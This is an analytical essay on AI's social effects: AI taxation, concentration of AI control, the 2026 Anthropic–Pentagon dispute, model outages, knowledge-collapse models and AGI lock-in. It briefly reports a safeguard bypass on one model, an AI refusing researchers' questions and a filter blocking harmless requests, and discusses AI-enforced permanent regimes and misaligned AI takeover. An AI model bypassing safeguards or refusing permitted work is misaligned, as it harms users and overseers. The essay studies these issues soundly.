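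Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They say the curse is taking effect when rich countries' budgets begin to look more like those of oil states. This is a useful warning sign because governments already publish the figures, but it cannot predict the political result. Norway and Saudi Arabia both have large oil revenues but very different governments.

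### Taxing AI where people use it

Governments could respond by taxing AI directly. Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a "token tax". Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and companies usually bill customers by the token. With a 10% tax, a company that charged a dollar would owe the government ten cents. The tax would apply only to sales to final users, so a company that bought AI to make something else would not pay it.

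The firms that rent out computing power would check the bills. They would first try to verify the number of tokens from outside, then fall back on an average rate for that kind of model, and finally inspect the system itself. The country where people use the AI would collect the tax, so a company could not avoid it by recording its profits in a tax haven. Countries without large AI companies would also get some revenue.

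A tax on AI spending might raise only modest revenue for a long time. If each person in a country spent $1,000 a year on AI, a 10% tax would raise $100 a head. To pay everyone $10,000 a year at that rate, spending on AI would have to reach $100,000 a head. Falling prices would also reduce the revenue. If the price of a token halved while people used 50% more tokens, revenue would fall by a quarter.

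People who run a model on their own computers would not get a bill to tax, which Irwin and his co-authors list as an unsolved problem. This creates a trade-off, because models that anyone can run are also one of the better protections against a few companies controlling AI. They also take seriously the possibility that the countries with the most powerful AI companies would block such taxes.

Irwin and his colleagues want governments to pass the tax early, before they lose their reasons to care what citizens want. They point to the first industrial revolution. Between 1790 and 1830, British output per worker grew quickly but wages hardly rose, partly because weavers who had lost their work to machines had little bargaining power. Their case for acting early holds even if the intelligence curse turns out to be mild, because a tax is easier to introduce before an industry is rich enough to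 fight it.

### Payments, shares and votes

A government could pay the proceeds of AI to everyone as a universal basic income. Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* make a good case that a much richer world could afford one. Drago and Laine doubt that governments would choose to. A country that taxed its AI companies heavily to support its people could fall behind one that did not, and no country has much reason to support foreigners. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, which found that large reductions in inequality almost always came from mass war, revolution, state collapse or plague rather than deliberate political choice.

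Public ownership would give people a claim that doesn't depend on next year's budget. A fund like Norway's, worth $300,000 a person, could pay each person about $9,000 a year if the government spent 3% of it annually. Norway built its fund over decades for fewer than six million people. Matching that amount per person for 340 million Americans would take about $100 trillion, not much less than the world produces in a year.

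Receiving money from the state also doesn't give people power over it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, facing a deficit, cut the payment by about half, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature had to approve the dividend each year like any other spending. Alaskans were angry, and the dividend became a major issue in later elections. They could fight for their money because they could still vote for somebody else, whereas people who couldn't replace their government would have to accept whatever it gave them.

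Pensioners show that people can have power without being needed at work. Most receive more from governments than they still pay in, and governments treat them carefully because they vote in large numbers. But pensioners live in countries that depend on everyone else's labour, so their example doesn't show whether elections would stay fair if hardly anyone were needed as a worker or a soldier.

Shares with voting rights would let citizens help choose a company's directors as well as receive a payment, but citizens would still need some way to use those votes. Norwegians control their fund indirectly, by electing the parliament that sets its rules, so their control depends on how well their democracy works. Broad ownership would probably help a country that already has working elections and courts, but do little for one that doesn't.

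### Who holds AI now

The AI supply chain is narrowest in hardware. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia designs most of those used for AI. An accident, a war or a government order affecting any of the three could delay AI companies everywhere.

Computing power is somewhat more widely spread, though most of it is in two countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) covers 500 large AI computing systems. About 75% of their capacity was in the United States and 15% in China. Companies owned about 80% of it, up from 40% in 2019, while the share held by governments and universities shrank. The data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total and are more than a year old, but the shift from public to private ownership was large.

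Irwin, Wu and Barez call the few countries with advanced AI chips the "Compute North", a term they take from earlier research. Those countries have first use of the chips and legal authority over them. Countries in the "Compute South" have to rent access, so a foreign government could in principle cut them off. The leading developers are in the same places. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are American, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are Chinese. Irwin, Wu and Barez describe Mistral in France and G42 in the United Arab Emirates as second-rank.

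For most of the world's people, the holders of AI are foreign companies that answer to foreign governments, and a voter in Kenya or Peru has no say over either.

### Rivals and open models

Several developers still compete, and none has kept a large lead for long. Each has to worry about losing customers and employees to the others.

Open-weight models spread control further. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run the models, change them and keep using them even if the developer objects. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. A hospital that could accept AI three months out of date would have an alternative if its supplier raised prices or withdrew the system.

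This protection has limits. Running a leading model for a whole country takes a great many chips, which brings back the first problem. Developers can stop publishing their models at any time. Three months might also matter a lot in a war or a cyberattack, or if AI began to speed up its own development.

Competition also makes it easier for a government to get round a company that refuses its demands. Suppose five developers could supply an army with AI for some disturbing purpose, and each has a 70% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the army would probably find a willing supplier. By contrast, one willing soldier is not enough for a general who needs tens of thousands to obey him. Having several suppliers therefore protects the public better against a single company than against the state.

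### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic refused to allow the US Department of Defense "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. It objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. After talks broke down, the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had normally kept for firms linked to foreign adversaries.

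| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary | Barred Anthropic from the department's supply chain under two separate laws |
| 27 August | A federal judge in California | Struck down the measures based on one law |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington | Upheld, by two votes to one, the order based on the other law |
| 13 October | Anthropic | Asked the full appeals court to rehear the case |
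| 18 November | The government | Urged the full court to refuse |

Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the Pentagon could decide Claude was the wrong product and choose another, but could not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms and criticising it in public. For instance, it could not tell contractors to stop doing unrelated business with the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

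The Washington court dealt with a law that defines supply-chain risk more broadly. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and deferred to the government because national security was involved. The judges considered evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the department's fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. They did not require hostile intent by Anthropic, though the dissenting judge thought the law did.

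The majority also held that the department had not followed the steps the law requires before excluding a company, but that the error was harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority found that the order came from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public statements. Judge Lin had concluded from the same facts that the government was retaliating.

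The ruling matters beyond one contract because it affects what Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to do, which is to limit governments' use of their systems and train those systems to refuse illegal orders. By the majority's reasoning, the way a company trains its model can be a security risk if it might restrict what the military does. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government version of Claude after delivery. The court was satisfied that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Seventeen former national security officials warned the court that developers would be reluctant to build in safeguards if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to exclusion.

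The government has a reasonable argument. Elected officials are supposed to control the armed forces, and a private company that decides what an army may do with its equipment has power that no voter gave it. People who worry about AI companies becoming too strong should not want them to have a veto over every government decision. But the courts and Congress can also set limits on the military, and neither had forbidden these uses, so the two sides were arguing over who decides when the law sets no limit.

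Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, still called Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 20 November. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays his CNBC interview. Those restrictions are much broader than the two objections Anthropic is known for. Asked whether the department still used Claude, he said it did not for "war activities". According to the same article, the military had used Anthropic's models during the Iran war, even after the talks collapsed.

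The designation was still in force in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Samuel Morse expects the full court to take up the case, pointing to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The government says the case raises no broad legal question that the full court needs to settle, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

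The government could exclude Anthropic from defence work, but it did not make the company drop its limits. Anthropic says its refusal cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It had enough other customers to survive, and listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November. A smaller company that sold mainly to the military would have found it much harder to refuse.

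### The White House accord

Four days after the Washington ruling, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing a voluntary accord with President Trump on "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that officials were considering whether to give the accord legal force.

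The promises acquired dates on 3 December, when officials met the companies again. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the schedule:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for checking that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways.
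- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

The accord is more specific than most voluntary commitments, and outsiders will be able to see whether the companies hire auditors on time. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the board committee is also part of the company. The accord also focuses mainly on whether models behave as intended. If an owner wanted too much power and the model did what the owner wanted, the auditor would have no reason to object.

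The government had already softened an earlier measure. In June, Trump signed an order asking companies to let officials examine new models before release, but cut the time for this voluntary review from 90 days to 30. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico, which called it the industry's latest victory over federal oversight.

In these cases the administration used its binding powers to secure the military's access to AI, but relied on promises to keep everyone else safe. That arrangement can suit both companies that want less regulation and officials who want fewer limits on their own use of AI. The public has a say only through elections and the courts.

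Some of the people who sell AI to the government also help it decide what to buy. On 30 September, Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian to recommend future military technology. Its leaders include Elon Musk, whose company had signed the accord the day before, and it reports to Emil Michael. Three watchdog groups sued in November, arguing that the panel had broken rules on public meetings and balanced membership. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that on 23 November a federal judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve the panel's records, but she has not yet decided whether the panel broke the law. The case shows why an outside court is useful when sellers advise the government, although it doesn't show that Musk has gained any improper influence.

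### Firms, the state or neither?

There is strong evidence that chips and computing power are concentrated in a few firms, but the evidence is weaker for models, where rivals catch up within months. A handful of companies in two countries supply most AI, though no single company controls it. These companies have persuaded the US government to ask for promises instead of passing rules.

The US executive has gained power over those companies as a customer and as a security authority, and one court has interpreted its security authority broadly. But the executive lost in California, won by one vote in Washington, and has not forced any developer to supply AI for a purpose the developer rejects. In the United States, a few firms and the executive therefore share control, and judges can overrule both. China's government controls its economy much more tightly, so Chinese developers would probably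 find it harder to refuse an order or challenge one in court.

All of this happened while the companies still needed staff and customers, and the government still needed taxpayers and soldiers, so we cannot infer from the cases of 2026 how either would behave without them. The history of the oil states suggests that courts and elections can survive a large unearned income if they are strong beforehand. But there is no example among those states of a country that kept its courts and elections after it had also stopped needing people to staff and defend them.

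## Could a society take its decisions back?

A society that regretted handing its decisions to AI would need people who could still make those decisions and had the power to do so. If it permanently lost either the ability or the power, it could not take the decisions back, but with both, even a terrible mistake could turn out to be a social disruption rather than an existential threat.

### How shared knowledge could run down

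In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) use a mathematical model to study whether a whole society would forget how to do something, which the experiments on individual skill cannot show. They assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms, so a list of symptoms is no use to a doctor who doesn't understand the disease.

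A doctor who puts effort into a hard case learns about both the patient and the disease. Knowing more about the patient helps her straight away. What she learns about the disease adds a little to what all doctors know, but too little for her to benefit from it herself. She therefore decides how hard to work with her patient in mind, and the profession's shared knowledge grows as a side effect.

The AI in the model advises the doctor about her patient but discovers nothing about diseases in general. As its advice improves, the doctor gains less from working out the case herself, so she puts in less effort. Her patients are better off for now. But diseases and treatments change, and shared knowledge goes out of date unless doctors keep adding to it.

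Acemoglu and colleagues write X for the amount of shared knowledge, measured by how precisely people can estimate the general facts they need. From one period to the next it becomes

X_next = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + λIe)),

where e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who share what they learn, λ is how much shared knowledge a unit of effort produces, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. People make more effort when X is high, because general knowledge makes it more useful to study a particular case. They make less when the AI is accurate. A shortage of knowledge can therefore discourage the effort that would end it.

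Whether this becomes a trap depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. If a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by less than 4%, every society that starts with some knowledge ends up at the same positive level of knowledge. More accurate AI lowers that level but does not create a trap. If effort falls by more than 4%, there is a tipping point. A society that starts above it keeps its knowledge, and one that starts below it eventually loses all of it. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a critical accuracy, every society eventually loses its knowledge, however much it starts with.

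A response that strong would be unusual in some settings. By most estimates, people change their working hours by well under 1% for each 1% change in pay. But learning may be easier to give up than paid work, especially if nobody checks whether you have done it.

Even without a trap, people's long-run welfare in the model rises with AI accuracy up to a point, then falls. In societies that have a tipping point and share knowledge among very many people, the best accuracy for welfare is more than 80% of the level that causes knowledge to collapse completely. A regulator who aimed for the best accuracy and overshot by a quarter would therefore cause that collapse.

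### A toy version

The following toy version is much simpler than the authors' model and is not theirs, but it has the same kind of tipping point. Let K be a society's shared knowledge and *a* the accuracy of its AI, both between 0 and 1. A fifth of the knowledge goes out of date each year, and people replace it only if they make an effort:

K_next = 0.8K + 0.2e.

People make the effort (e = 1) if K(1 − *a*) is greater than 0.3. Otherwise they make none (e = 0).

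If *a* is 0.5, people make the effort only when K is above 0.6. If K starts at 0.9, it rises to 0.92 the next year and approaches 1, but if it starts at 0.5, it falls to 0.4, then 0.32, and approaches 0. If *a* is 0.8, nobody makes the effort even when K is 1, so knowledge decays from every starting point.

Suppose a society with K = 1 adopts the AI with accuracy 0.8 and regrets it some years later. It could go back to an older AI with accuracy 0.5, or give up AI altogether.

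| Years with the better AI | Knowledge left | If it returns to the older AI | If it gives up AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | Recovers | Recovers |
| 3 | 0.51 | Decays | Recovers |
| 5 | 0.33 | Decays | Recovers |
| 6 | 0.26 | Decays | Decays |

After five years, the society could give up AI for three years, until its own knowledge had passed 0.6, and then safely use the older AI. After six years, even a permanent ban would come too late, because people would know too little for learning to seem worthwhile.

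For a society with a tipping point, Acemoglu and colleagues recommend the same sequence of suppressing the AI's advice until knowledge recovers, then limiting its accuracy permanently. They prove that this works only if the society would recover without any AI. The policy would also be very hard to carry out, because a regulator would have to make medical AI deliberately less accurate, immediately harming some patients to protect knowledge that others would need decades later. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider the policy politically infeasible and would rather improve how people pool knowledge that others have checked.

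The model supports that alternative, since better sharing always makes people better off and collapse less likely. But sharing has diminishing returns. Once very many people share what they learn, each doubling of their number adds only a fixed amount to the accuracy a society can tolerate.

### What if AI makes discoveries itself?

The paper also discusses "synthetic data", new knowledge that AI produces without human effort. It considers this realistic where a computer can check the result, as in games and formal proofs. Where checking is slow or expensive, an AI that learns from its own output may just repeat its mistakes.

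With a steady supply of reliable synthetic data, shared knowledge never falls to zero, although more accurate advice still reduces human effort and the total amount of knowledge. In the toy version, whether people would start learning again after giving up AI depends on how much knowledge AI had been adding. If it adds 0.04 a year, knowledge stops falling at 0.2, which is too low for them to start again. If it adds 0.08, knowledge stops falling at 0.4, which is enough.

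This extension is probably too pessimistic in one way, because it keeps the AI's supply of discoveries fixed while its advice improves. A better AI might also discover more. But discoveries that only AI can understand would not help people make their own decisions, so the relevant measure is how much knowledge people could use without AI, rather than the total amount in the world.

### How seriously to take the model

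Kallel and El Louadi point out that collapse depends on how much people reduce their effort, which nobody has measured. Professional standards or curiosity might keep people learning. People might also spend the time they save on harder problems and add to shared knowledge. If researchers found that this happened systematically, the central mechanism of Kallel and El Louadi's model would fail.

The best-known evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that questions on the site fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. Programmers have moved some of their questions elsewhere, but they may still be learning just as much in private chats and company documents that researchers cannot see.

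In the model in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann and Akçay, 2026), people can do a task themselves, use AI or do nothing. The AI gets worse because it learns from text that earlier AI wrote, so the harm does not depend on people forgetting anything. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people can also copy answers from an AI. Copying takes little effort, but it leaves the population no better off in the long run because copied answers go out of date. People avoid this problem if they can override the AI and learn for themselves after an answer fails.

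That way out works only if people notice the failure, and doctors who miss an adenoma often don't. I therefore expect knowledge to be most at risk in fields where mistakes take years to appear.

### What happened when AI stopped working

Real interruptions to AI access have so far been short. When Anthropic's Claude failed on 24 February 2026, users filed more than 4,700 error reports, and a startup founder claimed that productivity in Silicon Valley had fallen by 90%, according to NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*. Nobody had measured the drop, so the figure is better evidence of how dependent some programmers felt than of how much work stopped.

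On 25 November, ChatGPT had problems for 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026). The fault affected conversations, a coding agent and ChatGPT's office tools, though only some users reported trouble. Most people could presumably wait until the afternoon or try another company's chatbot.

Trying another chatbot was harder on 3 September, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems on the same morning. RTTNews' *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Hit Outages At The Same Time* (2026) reports that user complaints about ChatGPT rose from about 5,000 to over 74,000. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, was also failing, and some people speculated that it had contributed. Gândul's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini și Grok au avut probleme* adds that users in more than 70 countries reported trouble. Google's Gemini drew only about 435 complaints in the United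 States at its peak, compared with nearly 38,000 for ChatGPT. Gemini may have been a usable substitute, although the number of complaints also depends on how many people use each service.

Republic World's *Global AI Blackout* reports that OpenAI marked one fault as resolved the same day, while Anthropic had fixed most of its models but was still working on two.

Repairing the software can also be the quickest part of recovery. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. This was not an AI failure, but a hospital whose appointments and staffing all depend on an AI system could face similar disruption.

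### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

The longest withdrawal of a leading model began on 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it cut off everyone.

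The programmer Willison (2026) had set his computer to send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model replied at 6:57 pm Pacific time but was unavailable at 6:59. Users saw an error message with instructions to switch to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it. Users of Anthropic's own services got Fable 5 back the next day, but customers who reached it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. The restored model had a stricter filter that blocked harmless programming requests more often. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal.

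This case shows that a government can order a frontier model switched off and have the company comply within a day. It is much weaker evidence that a society could do without AI. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so institutions such as hospitals had not had time to reorganise around it. People who lost it could also switch to Opus 4.8, and in nearly all these cases the substitute was another AI system.

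Anthropic planned to restrict the model again a week after its return, this time for commercial reasons. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports that subscribers would have had to pay extra for it, and that Anthropic postponed the change after they complained. The company later decided to keep Fable 5 in its more expensive subscriptions. Willison (2026) thinks competition, mainly from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had made the original plan untenable. Customers had some power over what Anthropic withdrew because they could leave, but none over the government's order.

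### How AGI could make a regime permanent

A society might keep all its skills and still be unable to take its decisions back, because whoever held power would not let it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI would make it technically feasible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goals for millions of years. They do not claim that anyone is likely to build one.

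No past regime came close to this, and the paper explains how AGI could remove the main causes of their downfall.

| What ended or changed past regimes | Example | How AGI could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Death of the leader | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems do not age, and copies can replace any that are lost |
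| New technology and ideas | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | A dominant institution could restrict research and communication |
| Coups and revolts | Soldiers joined a coup or did nothing to stop it | AI could replace the soldiers |

A regime would also have to remember what it stood for. Founders can write a constitution, but later generations argue about what it means and cannot ask the founders. With AGI, the founders could leave behind an AI that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with them. Whenever a new question arose, officials could start a fresh copy and ask it. They could store copies on several continents, so that no single fire or earthquake would destroy them all.

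AI systems might change their goals as they learn about the world. The institution could regularly reset them to an earlier state, have other AI systems supervise them, or ask several copies and follow the majority. Suppose each of five copies has a 1% chance of having drifted from the founders' goals. If they drift independently, the chance that a majority has drifted is about 1 in 100,000.

A government could gradually become impossible to remove. At first it might want only enough stability to survive the next few decades, especially if AI had made wars and political upheavals more frequent. Once it had paid for automated police and constant checks on its AI systems, staying in power for another century might cost little more.

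### Could such a regime really last?

Rivalry is the most obvious obstacle to an institution that lasts millions of years. The argument that one could last that long assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and let it defend itself. China and the United States are nowhere near such an agreement, and leading AI companies still catch up with one another within months. Proponents reply that AI could make agreement easier, because countries that distrust each other could jointly design an AI to enforce a compromise. Each country would need to be able to check that nobody had given the AI a hidden loyalty.

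Errors are harder to rule out than the five-copy calculation suggests, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Finnveden and his co-authors are more confident that AI systems can store information and defeat challengers than that they can keep their goals. But an error would not necessarily let people take their decisions back, because a regime that lost control of its AI might give way to misaligned AI, which could be even harder to remove.

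The people in charge could also fall out with each other. A general and a president who have seized power together may want to preserve different things, and both may want to stay free to change their minds. The paper accepts that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution whose goals they could never alter.

It is also unclear how much an immortal leader would matter. The paper cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which ending ageing would extend the average dictator's rule by only four years. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, so AGI would have to protect a regime from rivals and revolts as well as from its leader's death.

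The writer Holden Karnofsky has used lock-in to argue that this could be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case and his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but nobody can test a claim about millions of years.

A regime might do permanent damage in far less time. If for fifty years it prevented people from learning to govern or practise medicine without AI, hardly anyone with those skills would still be working when it fell. A temporary loss of power could then lead to the loss of knowledge that Acemoglu and colleagues describe.

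The paper also points out that stability can be good. People might want to make basic rights very hard to remove, or build institutions that resist every kind of change except a democratic vote. A government that uses AI could similarly protect people's ability to stop using AI.

### Keeping people who can do the work

Compulsory training is the most direct protection against the knowledge-collapse trap. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the model, explains that AI erodes shared knowledge but does not eliminate it in professions where people have to keep learning. In the toy version, if a law required everyone to put at least 35% of full effort into learning, knowledge would never fall below 0.35. People would then find it worthwhile to learn again if the society gave up AI.

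People may not welcome working without AI. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a new experiment on how AI affects programmers' speed, which required them to do some tasks without it. METR considered the results unreliable because so many programmers declined to take part rather than work without AI. Those programmers may still have been able to do the work without it, but a hospital that scheduled days without AI could meet the same reluctance from its doctors.

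To test whether trained staff are a safeguard, a hospital could withdraw its AI without warning and have doctors read scans whose correct diagnoses are already known. It should decide beforehand what counts as a pass. The hospital from the first section needs 85 correct readings in 100, so 75 would be a fail. Retesting the doctors after three months of practice would show whether the skill comes back and how quickly.

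### Manual fallbacks

Skilled doctors are not much help if there are too few of them. The example hospital reads 50,000 scans a year, or about 137 a day. Suppose a doctor takes ten minutes to read a scan without AI and can read scans for seven hours a day. Two doctors could then read 84 scans a day, leaving about 53 unread.

An outage like ChatGPT's in November would hardly matter, because only about 25 scans would arrive in that time and the doctors could read them later that day. If the AI disappeared for 18 days, as Fable 5 did, about 950 scans would pile up. The hospital could read the most urgent ones first, but it would need four doctors to keep up with them all.

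A drill therefore has to last long enough for a backlog to appear. It should also involve several hospitals, since neighbouring hospitals may lose the same AI at the same time. RAND's planned audits of human agency could include such drills.

Even a successful 18-day drill would not show that a country could give up medical AI permanently. Training a radiologist takes more than ten years from the start of medical school. Existing doctors would have to cope until enough new ones had qualified, and someone would have to teach the trainees.

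### Several suppliers

A second supplier can help during an outage or a contract dispute, but only if it does not fail at the same time. Suppose each of two suppliers is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If they fail independently, a hospital that can switch instantly would have neither for about 53 minutes a year. If half of each supplier's downtime comes from a shared cloud service, the hospital would have neither for about 44 hours a year.

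The outages of 3 September are a reason to check for such shared weaknesses. A hospital could send all its scans to the second supplier for a week, then do the same again as if its usual cloud service were down. It should count the mistakes the second AI makes on the hospital's own patients, because two systems that do equally well on a public benchmark may perform differently on children's scans.

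Suppliers in the same country may also be subject to the same government order. An open-weight model on the hospital's own computers would be better protection, provided staff had used it before the emergency. Even with extra suppliers, the hospital would still need trained doctors.

### Expiry dates on delegated powers

A legislature could let an AI system decide benefit claims for three years, after which the power would return to officials unless the legislature voted to renew the AI's authority. People who wanted to take the decision back would only have to block the renewal. Without an expiry date, they would have to pass a new law, perhaps against the wishes of the AI's supplier and an agency that had dismissed most of its staff.

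England's Parliament has used this method since 1689, when it began to authorise a peacetime army for only a limited time, so the king could not keep one indefinitely without its consent. British governments still need regular renewals, although these have become routine.

In the Patriot Act of 2001, the US Congress set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. It later made 14 of them permanent and renewed the other two several times before letting them lapse in 2020. An expiry date guarantees another vote, but legislators may renew a power because they have become used to it or fear what would happen without it.

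That fear would be reasonable if no one at the benefits agency could still decide a claim. The law could therefore require a trial before each vote, in which a tenth of the agency's offices, chosen at random, worked without the AI for a month. Legislators could compare these offices' delays and mistakes with those of the other offices. If the offices without AI could not pay people on time, the legislature could not renew the power for a full term until the agency had hired and trained enough staff to pass another trial.

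## When would loss of control count as an existential catastrophe?

An expiry date gives legislators a regular chance to take a decision back from an AI system. A society that lost every such chance would have suffered a permanent loss. For the loss to be existential, it would also have to be drastic and affect humanity as a whole. Five imagined futures meet these conditions to very different degrees:

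| Case | How many people does it affect? | How badly? | Can they recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly anyone can work without AI, but elections, courts and schools still function | Nearly everyone | Moderately | Probably, within a generation |
| The AI services that run farms and power grids fail for a year | Perhaps everyone | Severely, with many deaths | Probably, but slowly |
| People are prosperous but decide nothing about humanity's future | Everyone | Disputed | No, by assumption |
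| A small group rules permanently | Everyone outside the group | It depends on the rulers | No, by assumption |
| AI systems let humans die out | Everyone | Totally, unless good successors make up for it | No |

### Lost skills and failed services

Suppose no doctor under sixty can read a scan without AI, and engineers and lawyers are just as dependent. Voters can still replace the government, which can still replace the AI. Sienicki and Sienicki would not call this an existential catastrophe, because people could still change the arrangement. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that societies adapt supports the same conclusion, since schools could again train people to work without AI.

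The futurist Spitz (2026) comes closest to calling mass deskilling existential in itself. He starts from Jean-Paul Sartre's idea that people define themselves through their choices, and concludes that curtailing humanity's agency is "a concrete existential risk". He argues that this could happen even without AGI, if AI became better than people at handling complex systems. But he gives little reason to think people could never relearn the skills they had lost. The loss could become permanent if deskilling pushed a society below the tipping point in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

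A long failure of AI services could kill far more people and still allow civilisation to recover. If a tenth of the world's 8.3 billion people died, about 7.5 billion would survive, roughly as many as were alive in 2016. Sienicki and Sienicki count a collapse as existential only if the survivors permanently lose the capacity for a viable civilisation, which need not resemble the one they had. By that definition, a collapse followed by a two-century recovery would not be existential. Kasirzadeh expects that accumulated damage could make a collapse from such a failure unrecoverable, so on her view it could be existential.

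System failure and deskilling are more dangerous together. If a power grid failed, a country whose engineers remembered how to run it by hand might restore the supply in weeks. After forty years of deskilling, a country would have to relearn the work while its people were short of food, and it might fail.

### Permanent rule by a few

By Bales's definition of disenfranchisement, a dictator who decided everything would not have disenfranchised humanity, because a human would still be in charge. Anyone who tracks only whether people or AI systems make the decisions would therefore miss such a dictatorship. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University made a similar point in *The Future of Human Agency*, Pew Research Center's 2023 collection of expert predictions, where he expected people in 2035 to be asking "which humans are in control".

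People who fear the few in command of AI have good reason to call permanent rule by a small group existential, since it could be the "unrecoverable dystopia" that Ord describes. But how bad permanent rule would be depends on the rulers, and those nobody could remove have treated their people very differently in Oman and Equatorial Guinea. A permanent loss of a tenth of the future's value, the figure one commenter on the coup report assumed, would be a terrible injustice to the people living under that rule, but arguably not drastic enough to meet the definition. The rule would meet it if the rulers kept most people in misery or wasted nearly everything humanity could have achieved.

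### Letting humans die out

AI systems could cause human extinction by lowering birth rates, without killing anyone. Suppose automated companies outbid families for land and energy, people can afford fewer children, and each generation is half the size of the one before. With 30 years between generations, the population would fall from 8.3 billion to about a thousand in roughly 700 years.

For most of that time people could still reverse the decline if they had enough influence. Bales points out that many of today's decisions are made by people who care whether humanity survives, and that this protection disappears if AI systems that lack this concern take over. Kulveit and colleagues therefore treat extinction as the most extreme outcome of gradual disempowerment. The critics who think only misaligned AI is an existential threat would reply that an aligned AI would warn people and help them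 stop the decline.

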